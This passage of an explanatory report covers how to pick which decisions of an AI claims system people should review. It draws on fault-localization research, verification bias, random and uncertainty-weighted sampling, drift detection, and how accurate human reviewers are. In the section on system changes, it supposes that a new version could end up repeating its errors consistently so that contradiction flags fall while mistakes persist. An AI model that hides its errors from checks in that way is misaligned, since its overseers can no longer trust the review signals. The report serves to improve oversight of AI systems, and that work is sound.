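Several faults at once also distort the ranking. Suppose a program passes ten tests and fails eight, six because of one faulty statement and two because of another. Each faulty statement runs only in the tests it causes to fail. The statement that causes six failures scores 0.87 and the one that causes two scores 0.50, but a harmless statement that runs in all 18 tests scores 0.67, which ranks it above a real fault. Once a programmer fixes the fault behind the six failures and reruns the tests, the other faulty statement's score rises to 1 and the harmless statement's falls to 0.33. An insurer that ranks decisions this way should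 therefore recalculate the scores after each correction.

Fault localization formulas cannot locate a fault that no test detects. When Pearson and colleagues planted faults in real programs, the programmers' own tests failed to expose 23% of them, and the researchers had to leave these out. The published accuracy of fault localization therefore applies only to faults that at least one test has exposed. In the invented system, 300 of the 500 errors raise no flag, so a better ranking of the flagged decisions would not find any of them.

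Sometimes there is no faulty statement to rank. In about 30% of real bug fixes, programmers add code that was missing, and every existing statement may be correct. Similarly, if an insurance system misses part of a claim, there is no decision on that part to rank.

### Planted faults and real ones

Researchers who compare localization techniques need programs with known faults, and most have used artificial ones. A tool often plants these by making small changes, such as replacing "and" with "or". Pearson and colleagues tested whether the results hold for mistakes programmers made. They repeated ten published comparisons between pairs of techniques on 3,242 artificial faults and 323 real faults from the same programs.

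Seven of the ten comparisons matched the published results on artificial faults, but none did on real faults. On real faults, the technique reported to be worse did better in four comparisons, and the difference in the other six was not statistically significant.

The table shows, for three techniques, the average share of the program's statements that a developer would read before reaching the fault, so lower is better.

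| Technique | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Metallaxis | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| MUSE | 7.9% | 20.6% |

Metallaxis and MUSE alter each statement in turn and record whether the test results change. This gives them an unfair advantage on artificial faults. If a tool planted a fault by changing "and" to "or", one of the technique's alterations may change it back and make the failing tests pass. A single small change almost never repairs a real fault. About 10% of real faults also involve statements that these techniques can't alter, so those statements end up at the bottom of the list.

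Tests of AI review signals carry the same risk. If researchers planted errors in an AI system's decisions by having it ignore the word "not", a negation check would probably perform very well, but it might catch none of the errors the system makes in ordinary use. An insurer should therefore judge its checks by the errors that reviewers have found in real decisions.

The choice of formula, the focus of most earlier papers, mattered little. Most of the variation in the scores came from the faults themselves, some of which were far easier to find than others. The formula accounted for no more than 2% of the remaining variation.

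Averages over a whole program also make the techniques look more useful than they are. Reading 4% of a 10,000-statement program means reading 400 statements, which few people will do. Pearson and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of practitioners would not look beyond the first ten statements. DStar, the best existing technique by average score, put a faulty statement in the top ten for 39% of 395 real faults. The researchers' own combination of techniques raised this to 45%. When they required the top ten to contain every statement that needed correcting, the combination's success rate was only 26%. The difference between average scores and top-ten results resembles the difference between a signal's AUROC and its capture rate on a small budget.

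### Do ranked lists help people find faults?

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, gave 34 graduate students two programs with one bug each. One was a Tetris game in which square blocks rose when the player rotated them. The other was a library for reading the XML data format, and its bug was harder to find. For some tasks, the students had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula, an older formula than Ochiai.

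The main experiment had 24 students. Those with the list took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds on the Tetris bug, compared with 14 minutes 14 seconds for those without it. The gap on the XML bug was about two minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the strongest students were significantly faster on Tetris with the list.

Parnin and Orso then tested ten more students and changed the lists for five of them, moving the Tetris fault from 7th place down to 35th and the XML fault from 83rd up to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, but with only five students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a large effect.

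Another of their results, which is harder to explain away, challenges the assumption that people using a ranked list will recognise the fault when they reach it. Of ten students who clicked on the faulty statement, only one stopped using the list at that point. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average.

*Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (Xie and colleagues, 2016) describes a much larger experiment, with 207 participants and 17 tasks. The ranked list generally didn't make debugging more efficient, and it may have made participants slightly worse at detecting faults. They usually just skimmed the statements the list pointed to.

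Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2016), objected that both experiments had used students and small programs. They recruited 36 professional developers from two Chinese companies and gave each one four of 16 real bugs from large open-source projects. A third of the developers had a list with the fault in the top five, a third had a list with the fault ranked sixth to tenth, and the rest had no list.

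| Position of the fault in the list | Bugs fixed | Average time for a successful fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 98% | 11 minutes |
| 6 to 10 | 94% | 16 minutes |
| No list | 77% | 26 minutes |

Both lists made a large and statistically significant difference, but no localization tool had produced them. The researchers placed the fault at a set position in each list and filled the other positions with random statements that the tests had run. The experiment therefore measured how much a list helps when it contains the fault, and lists from real tools often omit it.

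The bugs came from the same collection that Pearson and colleagues used, so we can roughly estimate what a real tool would achieve. Their best combination put a faulty statement in the top five for 36% of bugs and in places six to ten for another 9%. If developers lost no time on lists without the fault, the average fix would take about 20 minutes instead of 26. The true saving would probably be smaller, because developers would spend time on those lists too.

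The developers' behavior also shows that people quickly lose patience with a list. Eighteen of the 24 who had a list went through the first five statements in order, but only eight continued in order to the sixth. One said that he trusted only the top five, and that if the faulty statement was lower, he would lose confidence in the tool and pick statements at random.

de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization*, used the lists that a real tool, Jaguar, had produced from Ochiai scores. They recruited 26 people, mostly through Brazilian universities, and gave each of them one bug to find with Jaguar and one without. Jaguar ranked the faulty lines 18th and 31st, well outside the top ten. Even so, 12 of the 26 found the bug with Jaguar and only five found it without. Those who succeeded with Jaguar were about 22% faster on average,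 but the difference was not statistically significant.

Their records also show that 18 people clicked on the faulty line at least once with Jaguar, compared with seven without it. Nobody found a bug without clicking on the line. About two-thirds of those who clicked on it with Jaguar recognised the fault (12 of 18), a similar proportion to those without it (5 of 7). These numbers are small, but they suggest that Jaguar led more people to the faulty line without making them better at recognising the fault. *Human Attention During Localization* (2025) tracked people's eyes as they looked for bugs and found that even the unsuccessful participants looked at the faulty line. The successful ones returned to it or spent longer on it.

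The experiments suggest that a ranked list is useful if the fault is near the top, and sometimes even if it isn't, but that the list alone is not enough. Many of Parnin and Orso's students wanted to know why a statement was on the list. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* reports that users typically label any confusing error message as false. An insurer that flags a claim should therefore show the reviewer the two conflicting answers.

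All of these people also worked without the AI coding agents that now do much debugging, so the time savings are a poor guide to savings today. The difficulty of recognising a fault on sight is probably more general.

### Where the comparison breaks down

One fault in a program usually causes many failures, and a programmer who corrects the faulty line removes all of them. A fault localization tool has therefore succeeded if its ten top-ranked statements include a single faulty one. Correcting an AI decision during review improves the outcome for one customer but leaves the system unchanged, so an insurer that can review 400 decisions needs those 400 to include as many errors as possible.

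Errors with a shared cause are more like program faults, and an insurer could look for them by ranking features of the claims, such as the policy clauses they involve, instead of decisions. But the Ochiai formula could mislead the insurer, because it gives higher scores to features present in most of the failures. Suppose contradiction checks flag 800 of 10,000 decisions, including 60 of the 100 that involve a clause on gradual damage. That clause has an Ochiai score of 60/√(800 × 100) = 0.21. A harmless clause that appears in every policy scores 800/√(800 × 10,000) = 0.28 and ranks higher, even though decisions on gradual damage are flagged at 7.5 times the overall rate. The z-score from Engler and colleagues works better. With p₀ set to the overall flag rate of 8%, it is about 19 for the gradual-damage clause and 0 for the harmless one.

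Localization also depends on overlapping tests. In the example with five claims, D stood out because two failed checks both involved it. If staff only rephrase the question about each claim, every check involves a single decision, and a failed check gives them no information about the other decisions. To rank decisions the way debuggers rank statements, they need checks that compare claims with each other.

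Programs also tend to behave the same way on every run, so a test that fails once will usually fail again. A language model's answers can change between runs, so staff would have to repeat the checks to get a stable ranking.

The most important difference from debugging is that a consistency check compares the system only with itself, so it can't expose a mistake the system makes every time. In the studies of real bugs, developers who knew what the program should do wrote most of the tests, so a failed test meant that the output differed from a right answer that came from outside the program. An insurer can use this kind of test too, by keeping a set of old claims whose correct outcomes people have already established, including a few for burst pipes, and running the system on them whenever the system changes. If the system refuses the burst-pipe claims, the test will fail even if all the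 system's answers agree with each other.

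## Why keep some of the budget for random review?

A set of old claims with known outcomes shows whether the system still makes mistakes that people have already found, but not how many of this month's unflagged decisions are wrong. To learn that, someone has to review some of those decisions, most of which will turn out to be correct.

### What flagged decisions can't reveal

If the insurer's staff use all 400 reviews on flagged decisions, they catch about 100 errors and learn that a quarter of flagged decisions are wrong. The contradiction checks flag only 200 of the 500 errors, but the staff can't see this from their records, because every error they find is in a flagged decision. Customers' appeals would expose some of the other 300 errors, but not the claims that the insurer paid and should have refused, because nobody appeals those.

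Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when people with a positive test result are more likely to get the definitive examination than people with a negative one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 people and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find cancer in five. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only one in ten people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found suggest about 50 among all 400. The 50 cancers found among the 75 people with abnormal scans suggest about 67 among all 100. The scan therefore picked up about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

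Evaluations of medical AI often have this weakness. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, names verification bias as the studies' main limitation. Only seven used a cancer registry to follow up women who screened negative.

### Splitting the 400 reviews

Suppose the staff review 300 flagged decisions and 100 drawn at random from the 9,200 unflagged ones. They catch about 75 errors in the first group and three in the second, or 78 in total, compared with about 100 if they had reviewed 400 flagged decisions. They catch 22 fewer errors, but they can use the random sample to estimate how many errors the checks miss.

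If three of the 100 unflagged decisions reviewed are wrong, the estimated error rate for all unflagged decisions is 3%, close to the true 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the whole unflagged group could contain from about 57 to 780 errors.

To estimate the error rate for all 10,000 decisions, the staff weight each group's rate by its size:

0.08 × 25% + 0.92 × 3% = 4.8%

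The true rate is 5%. The margin of error for the weighted estimate is about 3.2 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from the small sample of unflagged decisions. Choosing all 400 reviews at random would reduce the margin to 2.1 points, but it would catch only 20 errors.

The table shows other ways to split the 400 reviews. The margins are rough for the smaller samples because an error rate can't fall below zero.

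| Random reviews of unflagged decisions | Errors caught by all 400 reviews | Margin for the unflagged error rate | Chance that the random sample has no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | No estimate | – |
| 25 | 95 | ±7.0 points | 44% |
| 50 | 89 | ±4.9 points | 19% |
| 100 | 78 | ±3.5 points | 4% |
| 200 | 57 | ±2.5 points | 0.1% |

The staff don't need a precise answer every month. If the system stays the same, they can combine a year of samples, and 1,200 random reviews would reduce the margin of error for unflagged decisions to about one percentage point.

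A single month gives a very unstable estimate of the share of errors that the checks flag. With three errors in the random sample, the staff would estimate 200 errors among flagged decisions and 276 among the rest, so the checks would appear to flag 42% of all errors. With two errors in the sample, that figure would be 52%, and with four, 35%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in their example. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure for the scan would have been 77% instead of 57%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which only a tenth had the definitive test. This study measured the AUROC about as precisely as a study of 100 people who all had that test.

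A school health programme in Shanghai used nearly the same design as the insurer. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China*, screened 5,026 students for curvature of the spine with a physical examination and an AI system that scans the back. They X-rayed all 185 students who screened positive and confirmed the condition in 160. They also X-rayed a random 300 of the 4,841 who screened negative, and found two cases. Screening had therefore found 160 of the 162 confirmed cases, or 98.8%. But the random sample covered only about one in 16 of the students who screened negative, so its two cases suggest about 32 missed cases overall, which lowers the estimate to 83.2%. Because that estimate rests on only two missed cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 98%.

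### When the random sample has no errors

A random sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n random reviews find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n reviews without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n (the "rule of three").

If the insurer's staff found no errors in their 100 unflagged decisions, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 276 errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged decisions are wrong, they would need 300 random reviews with no errors.

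Larger samples can support stronger conclusions, but only about the cases they represent. A commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* discusses an AI tool that assesses skin lesions. Doctors found no skin cancer in 1,783 patients whom the tool had marked as eligible for discharge, and the tool's evaluators concluded that low-risk lesions didn't need a second reading. By the rule of three, the rate of missed cancers could still be as high as about one in 600. The commentary also objects that the tool had assessed only 75% of the 14,500 cases. If doctors had withheld ambiguous lesions from the tool, the one-in-600 limit might not apply to those lesions.

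### Giving every decision some chance of review

Under the split budget, each flagged decision has a 37.5% chance of review (300 out of 800) and each unflagged decision has about a 1.1% chance (100 out of 9,200). Dividing 1 by these chances gives weights of 2.67 and 92. Multiplying the 75 errors found in the flagged group and the three found in the unflagged group by their weights gives 200 and 276, the same totals as before.

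This is inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson described in 1952. It allows each decision to have its own chance of review, so the staff could base that chance on both contradictions and an uncertainty estimate. They must know every chance, and none can be zero, because no weight can make up for decisions that can never enter the sample.

The IRS, the US tax authority, has the same two aims as the insurer. It audits suspicious returns to recover money, and it also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They simulated choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, using the random samples from 2006 to 2014, whose audit results were already known.

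| Choice of returns | Unreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Higher chances for riskier returns, with weighting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

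The first two methods used a model to predict what the unaudited returns would have shown. When the model was trained only on suspicious returns, its estimate was off by 16.4% on average. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random cut this to 6.1%. The third method gives every return a known chance of being audited and weights the results, which removes the bias in theory and nearly did so here. But its estimates varied between simulations about 1.7 times as much as those from a fully random sample. The differences in money found among the first three methods could have been due to chance, so the researchers detected little or no loss from choosing some returns at random.

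An agency may need an unbiased estimate even if it varies more than a biased one. Henderson and colleagues cite 2018 federal guidance under which agencies should estimate improper payments with a margin of three points or better. In a single month, the insurer's split budget would give a margin of 3.2 points, just missing that standard.

### Active statistical inference

Weighted sampling uses only the cases that people review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use a model's predictions for all the others. Their estimate of an average is

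estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ f(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) × ξᵢ / π(xᵢ) ]

For the insurer, n is the number of decisions, and yᵢ is 1 if decision i is wrong and 0 if it is right. f(xᵢ) is the predicted chance that decision i is wrong, π(xᵢ) is the chance that decision i is reviewed, and ξᵢ is 1 if someone reviews it and 0 otherwise.

An unreviewed decision contributes its predicted chance of being wrong to the estimate, and reviewed decisions correct for errors in the predictions. For example, a decision with a predicted 5% chance of being wrong and a 2% chance of review contributes 0.05 if nobody reviews it. If someone reviews it and finds it right, it contributes 0.05 − 0.05/0.02 = −2.45. If the decision is right, its average contribution over many repetitions is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × (−2.45) = 0, which is the correct value. Wrong decisions average 1, which is also correct. The estimate is therefore unbiased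 however bad the predictions are, and bad predictions only make it less precise.

Zrnic and Candès also worked out which chances of review make the estimate most precise. Each case's chance should be proportional to the expected size of the prediction's error:

π(x) ∝ √( E[(y − f(x))² | x] )

In the invented system, if each group's error rate is the only prediction available, this expected size is 0.43 for a flagged decision and 0.18 for an unflagged one. Each flagged decision should therefore be about 2.4 times as likely to get a review. But there are so many more unflagged decisions that they should receive about 330 of the 400 reviews, and flagged ones about 70. This split would reduce the margin for the overall error rate to 1.9 points, slightly better than the lottery's 2.1, and would catch about 28 errors.

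The best rule for measuring errors is therefore a poor one for catching them. An insurer that mainly wants to catch errors should devote a larger share of its reviews to flagged decisions than this rule would. It can still use the estimator, which works as long as every decision has a known chance of review above zero.

The gain over random selection is small here because the flags predict errors only weakly. Zrnic and Candès had much better predictions in their tests. The table shows how many fewer labels their method needed than a random sample to produce a confidence interval of the same width.

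| Quantity | Saving over a random sample with no model | Saving over a random sample with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Link between age and income in California | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20–25% |

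In three of the four tests, most of the saving came from using predictions, and choosing cases by uncertainty added less. A survey about Biden that would have needed 100 answers without a model needed about 20 with predictions and randomly chosen respondents, and about 15 when the researchers also used uncertainty to choose whom to ask.

### When the uncertainty scores are poor

If the uncertainty score is wrong, dividing by a small chance of review can distort the estimated error rate, and the errors a system makes with confidence distort it most. Suppose the insurer makes the chance of review proportional to the system's doubt, and the system is so sure of its burst-pipe refusals that each has a 1 in 2,500 chance of review. In most months, nobody reviews any of the 60 wrong refusals. In a month when someone reviews one, that single error counts as about 2,500 errors and adds 25 percentage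 points to the estimated error rate.

Zrnic and Candès limit the damage by giving every decision some chance of review. By default, that chance is the average of one based on the decision's uncertainty score and one that is the same for every decision. With 400 reviews of 10,000 decisions, the equal chance is 4%, so no decision's chance of review can fall below 2%, and no error can count as more than 50 errors.

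But a mixture can still do worse than random selection. When Zrnic and Candès trained their survey model on only ten answers, choosing people by its uncertainty gave wider intervals than choosing at random. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers solved the problem. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the published code for the version that updates its model as answers arrive. On the election survey, ignoring the uncertainty scores gave slightly narrower intervals than the half-and-half mixture. On three more datasets, ignoring them did about as well or better. Their mathematical analysis suggests that poor scores may not fully explain these results.

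Instead of fixing the mixture at half, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose it from the data. Their preferred formula is

chance of review ∝ (chance based on uncertainty)^(1 − ρ) × (equal chance)^ρ

When ρ is 0, a case's chance of review depends entirely on its uncertainty score, and when ρ is 1, the method is a lottery. For the burst-pipe refusals, a ρ of 0.5 would raise the chance of review from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 250, before rescaling to fit the budget. To set ρ, the researchers first label every case in an initial batch and use those labels to estimate how large the model's errors are. They then pick the ρ that would give the most precise result if those estimates were wrong in the most harmful way, up to a set limit. This keeps the method close to a lottery when the initial batch is small, and ρ falls as the batch grows and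 the estimates improve.

Li and colleagues tested the method on texts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had labeled for political bias, politeness and misinformation, using the confidence the model stated. GPT-4o was overconfident, so choosing texts in proportion to its doubt often gave wide intervals. The robust method was essentially never worse than either that approach or random selection. But its guarantee holds only for large samples, and a badly chosen limit can push the method too far toward either alternative.

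*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes another approach. OPAL learns a smooth curve that converts uncertainty scores into chances of review. Because cases with similar scores get similar chances, one faulty score has less influence. Ma and Candès used OPAL on 19,596 patients' chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in people under and over 40. The estimate was about as precise as one from a random sample nearly three times as large without using a model.

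A harder test used tissue images from 932 breast cancer patients to compare how common one subtype was in Black and white women. The classifier was about 80% accurate but missed many cases of the subtype, especially among Black women, who made up a fifth of the patients. Choosing images in proportion to uncertainty was hardly more precise than a random sample with no model. OPAL was more precise, mainly with larger budgets. In a simulation with groups of unequal size and poor predictions, only OPAL was more precise than a random sample with no model, because using predictions made the other methods less precise.

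The updating version of active inference also takes cases in a fixed order and can't return to one it has skipped. An insurer that reviews a month's decisions together doesn't need this limit. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) instead pick each case from all those still unreviewed, update the model after each answer, and give every remaining case some chance of being picked. Their method also uses exactly the planned number of reviews, whereas separate random draws for each decision could easily produce 370 or 430 reviews instead of 400. On eight datasets, their method was more precise than the fixed-order version in the vast majority of tests. But comparisons with simpler methods, including plain random sampling, were mixed, and in some cases the extra adaptation made the estimates worse.

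An insurer with a new system and few reviewed decisions should therefore start with simple random samples from the flagged and unflagged groups. Once it has enough reviews to test whether its uncertainty scores predict errors, it can give some decisions in each group a higher chance of review than others.

### When the system or its inputs change

A monthly sample of 100 can track a stable system over a year, but it is slow to reveal a sudden change. Suppose a new version doubles the error rate among unflagged decisions, from 3.3% to 6.5%, and staff raise an alarm if at least seven of the 100 are wrong. If nothing had changed, that threshold would give a false alarm in about one month in 20. Staff would notice the doubling in its first month only about half the time. With 200 random reviews and an alarm at 12 or more errors, they would notice it about two-thirds of the time.

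The random share should rise when the developers release a new version or the insurer changes its rules, and fall again once the results are steady. Going from 100 random reviews to 200 for one month means catching about 22 fewer errors. After either change, the staff also have to stop combining new results with old ones, because the old ones came from a system that no longer exists.

A new version of the AI system can make the flags misleading too. If the number of flagged decisions drops from 800 to 200, the developers may have corrected the errors, or they may have trained the system to repeat them consistently. Reviewers can't tell which happened from the flagged decisions alone, but they can find out by checking a random sample of the rest.

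A change in the inputs may affect only a few decisions. If the insurer starts to cover home batteries and receives 200 unflagged battery claims in a month, a random sample of 100 from the 9,200 unflagged decisions will include only about two. The staff should draw a separate random sample from the battery claims. Even 30 reviews without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to 10% among these claims.

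*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests looking for deterioration where a model is most uncertain, since models often perform worst there. That could find some problems sooner, but it would miss a new kind of error that the system makes with confidence. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an auditor that samples from a group of likely failures when earlier reviews point to a large enough one, and otherwise explores more widely.

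Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A monthly check with a 1-in-20 chance of a false alarm will produce at least one in about 46% of years, even if the system never changes. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, so staff can look at the results after every review.

Many organisations don't plan for such checks. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites a 2021 review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US medical regulator had a plan for monitoring after release.

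If the system improves, random review becomes less informative. If 0.3% of unflagged decisions were wrong, a monthly sample of 100 would contain no errors in about three months out of four. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes a method for such low rates. It divides decisions into groups and, within each group, gives decisions with a higher predicted risk a greater chance of review. The insurer could also combine several months of samples, but it would then notice changes later.

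## Which flagged decisions repay a reviewer's time?

Counting the errors a signal catches gives every error the same weight, however large the loss. Suppose the insurer's checks flag two claims. The decision on a cracked phone screen has a 50% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost the customer $100. The decision on a damaged roof has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost $2,000. A reviewer who starts with the decision most likely to be wrong opens the phone claim, where the expected loss is $50. The expected loss on the roof claim is $200, so reviewing it is worth four times as much.

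Chow's rule gives the same answer if staff use each decision's own cost of error. Flagged decisions are wrong 25% of the time and unflagged ones 3.3%, so an unflagged claim should be reviewed before a flagged one if it has more than about eight times as much at stake.

All this assumes that the reviewer can correct the mistake. If builders have already replaced the roof and the photographs are poor, the reviewer may have only a one-in-five chance of working out the correct payment. The expected benefit of that review then falls to $40, and the phone claim comes first again.

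### A score for the value of a review

Park and colleagues combine these considerations in one formula:

review value = (r × c × h) / q

Here r is the chance that an answer is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it (from 0 to 1), h is the harm it would do, and q is the cost of the review. If one review would lead staff to correct a group of near-duplicate decisions, h should include the harm from all of them.

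The researchers compared two ways to choose 20% of 720 test answers for review. The answers covered financial tables and scientific claims, and half were wrong, containing five kinds of planted error. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, while ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest share possible at that review rate.

The two rankings differed much more in how many errors the reviews could repair. The researchers counted an error as repaired only if the data supplied a definite correction. With the same number of reviews, ranking by risk repaired about 43 errors and left 88.1% of the wrong answers in place, while ranking by review value repaired about 102 and left 71.6%.

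The table shows which errors the review-value ranking selected in one run.

| Planted error | Assumed ease of correction (c) | Errors planted | Errors reviewed | Errors with a definite correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| Reversed direction, such as a rise for a fall | 0.81 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 60 | 13 | 32 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 120 | 45 | 0 |
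| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking never selected an answer that overstated its scope, so a team that relied on it would neither correct such errors nor learn how common they were. The ranking also left 67% of errors, weighted by harm, unreviewed, compared with 55% for ranking by risk alone, because the researchers had assumed that the most harmful errors were hard to correct.

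They set the values of c by hand, for errors they had planted. Each value is the product of two scores, one for whether the evidence shows what to correct and one for whether there is a single clear correction. When they raised both scores by 0.2, the advantage of the review-value ranking disappeared. The advantage was also smaller when errors were rarer. With 5% of answers wrong, as in the invented system, 63% of errors remained after ranking by risk and 55% after ranking by review value.

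No people took part in the reviews. A human reviewer can stop a doubtful answer without knowing the right one, but this test doesn't count that as a success.

### Knowing where to look

A contradiction can make a review quicker if it points to a specific problem. If the system reads a claim file several times and gives different end dates for the policy, the reviewer can check the date first. If it approves a claim on one run and refuses it on the next, the reviewer may have to read the whole file.

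In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used a simulation to compare the value of risk scores, which rank cases but leave staff to search them, with that of AI flags for specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. SNAP helps low-income households in the United States buy food, and from October 2027 states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits.

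Of 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% threshold, risk scores alone brought 25 below it, and flags combined with risk scores brought 26 below it. Where both approaches succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

Much of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and corrects the errors there half the time, while checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. If errors were equally common in the searched parts and the flags, a minute spent checking flags would correct 3.2 times as many errors as a minute spent searching. The simulation also used a rate of 80% for flags that are real, compared with 25% in the invented system. Checking flags alone brought only 19 jurisdictions below the threshold, since flags can't reveal income that an applicant never reported.

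### When the reviewer is wrong

The yields calculated so far for the invented system hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested how well doctors do this. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but made it right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

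The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so they overrode 58% of its answers and accepted the other 42%. The researchers had also paired the recordings in that block with pictures of different heart sounds, as a further sign that something was wrong. Only six participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

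Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Their unassisted accuracy did not decline significantly, but they often abandoned correct answers. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

Reviewers can also turn right decisions into wrong ones. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants only 81%. A calculation of what reviews achieve should therefore include both kinds of mistake:

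net errors removed = n × [P × s − (1 − P) × f]

Here n is the number of reviews, P is the signal's precision, s is the share of wrong decisions reviewers correct, and f is the share of right decisions they overturn. The table uses 58% for s and an invented 5% for f.

| How staff choose 400 decisions | Errors among them | Errors corrected | New errors | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 20 | 12 | 19 | −7 |
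| By contradictions | 100 | 58 | 15 | 43 |
| By disagreement with an equally accurate second model | 200 | 116 | 10 | 106 |

If reviewers miss the same share of errors for every signal, those misses reduce every signal's yield by the same proportion. The errors that reviewers introduce do the most damage when precision is low. These reviewers would do more harm than good with any signal with precision below about 8%. They would also distort the insurer's measurements, because in a random sample they would call 7.7% of decisions wrong when the true figure was 5%. Staff can still use the sample, but they need to check it more slowly and carefully.

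Less skilled reviewers could make even flagged decisions worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI. The advice was wrong 25% of the time, the same rate as the insurer's flagged decisions. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice but also 28% of the right advice. At those rates, reviewing 400 flagged decisions would correct about 39 errors and create about 83.

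Trained claims handlers should do better than car buyers, but expertise doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected an AI's diagnosis gave the right one in only 33 of 104 cases.

One safeguard is to have a person judge the case without seeing the AI's answer, and to ask a second person only if the first disagrees with the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found this more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice, mainly because it preserved more of the AI's correct decisions. If the second person judged independently and had the car buyers' error rates, the insurer's net loss would shrink from about 44 decisions to 8. But with the more careful reviewers in the table, the net benefit would fall from 43 decisions to 33, because the second person would reject some good corrections.

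Hiding the AI's answer doesn't prevent every shared mistake, apparently because some cases mislead both people and AI. In the simulated consultations of *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases. Physicians who hadn't seen the suggestion gave it in 19 of 47, and the difference could be due to chance.

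An insurer can test its own reviewers. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. Twenty errors a month would measure the catch rate to within about six percentage points after a year. The insurer should also include decisions known to be right, to measure how often reviewers overturn them. It should take the errors from past cases, since artificial ones may be easier to spot.

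### Tired and hurried reviewers

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people's accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% in their first ten judgments to 60.9% in judgments 21 to 30, though the analysis didn't adjust for people who dropped out. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no decline among judges looking for AI-assisted writing. But their choices were close to an even split from the start, so they may have had little accuracy to lose.

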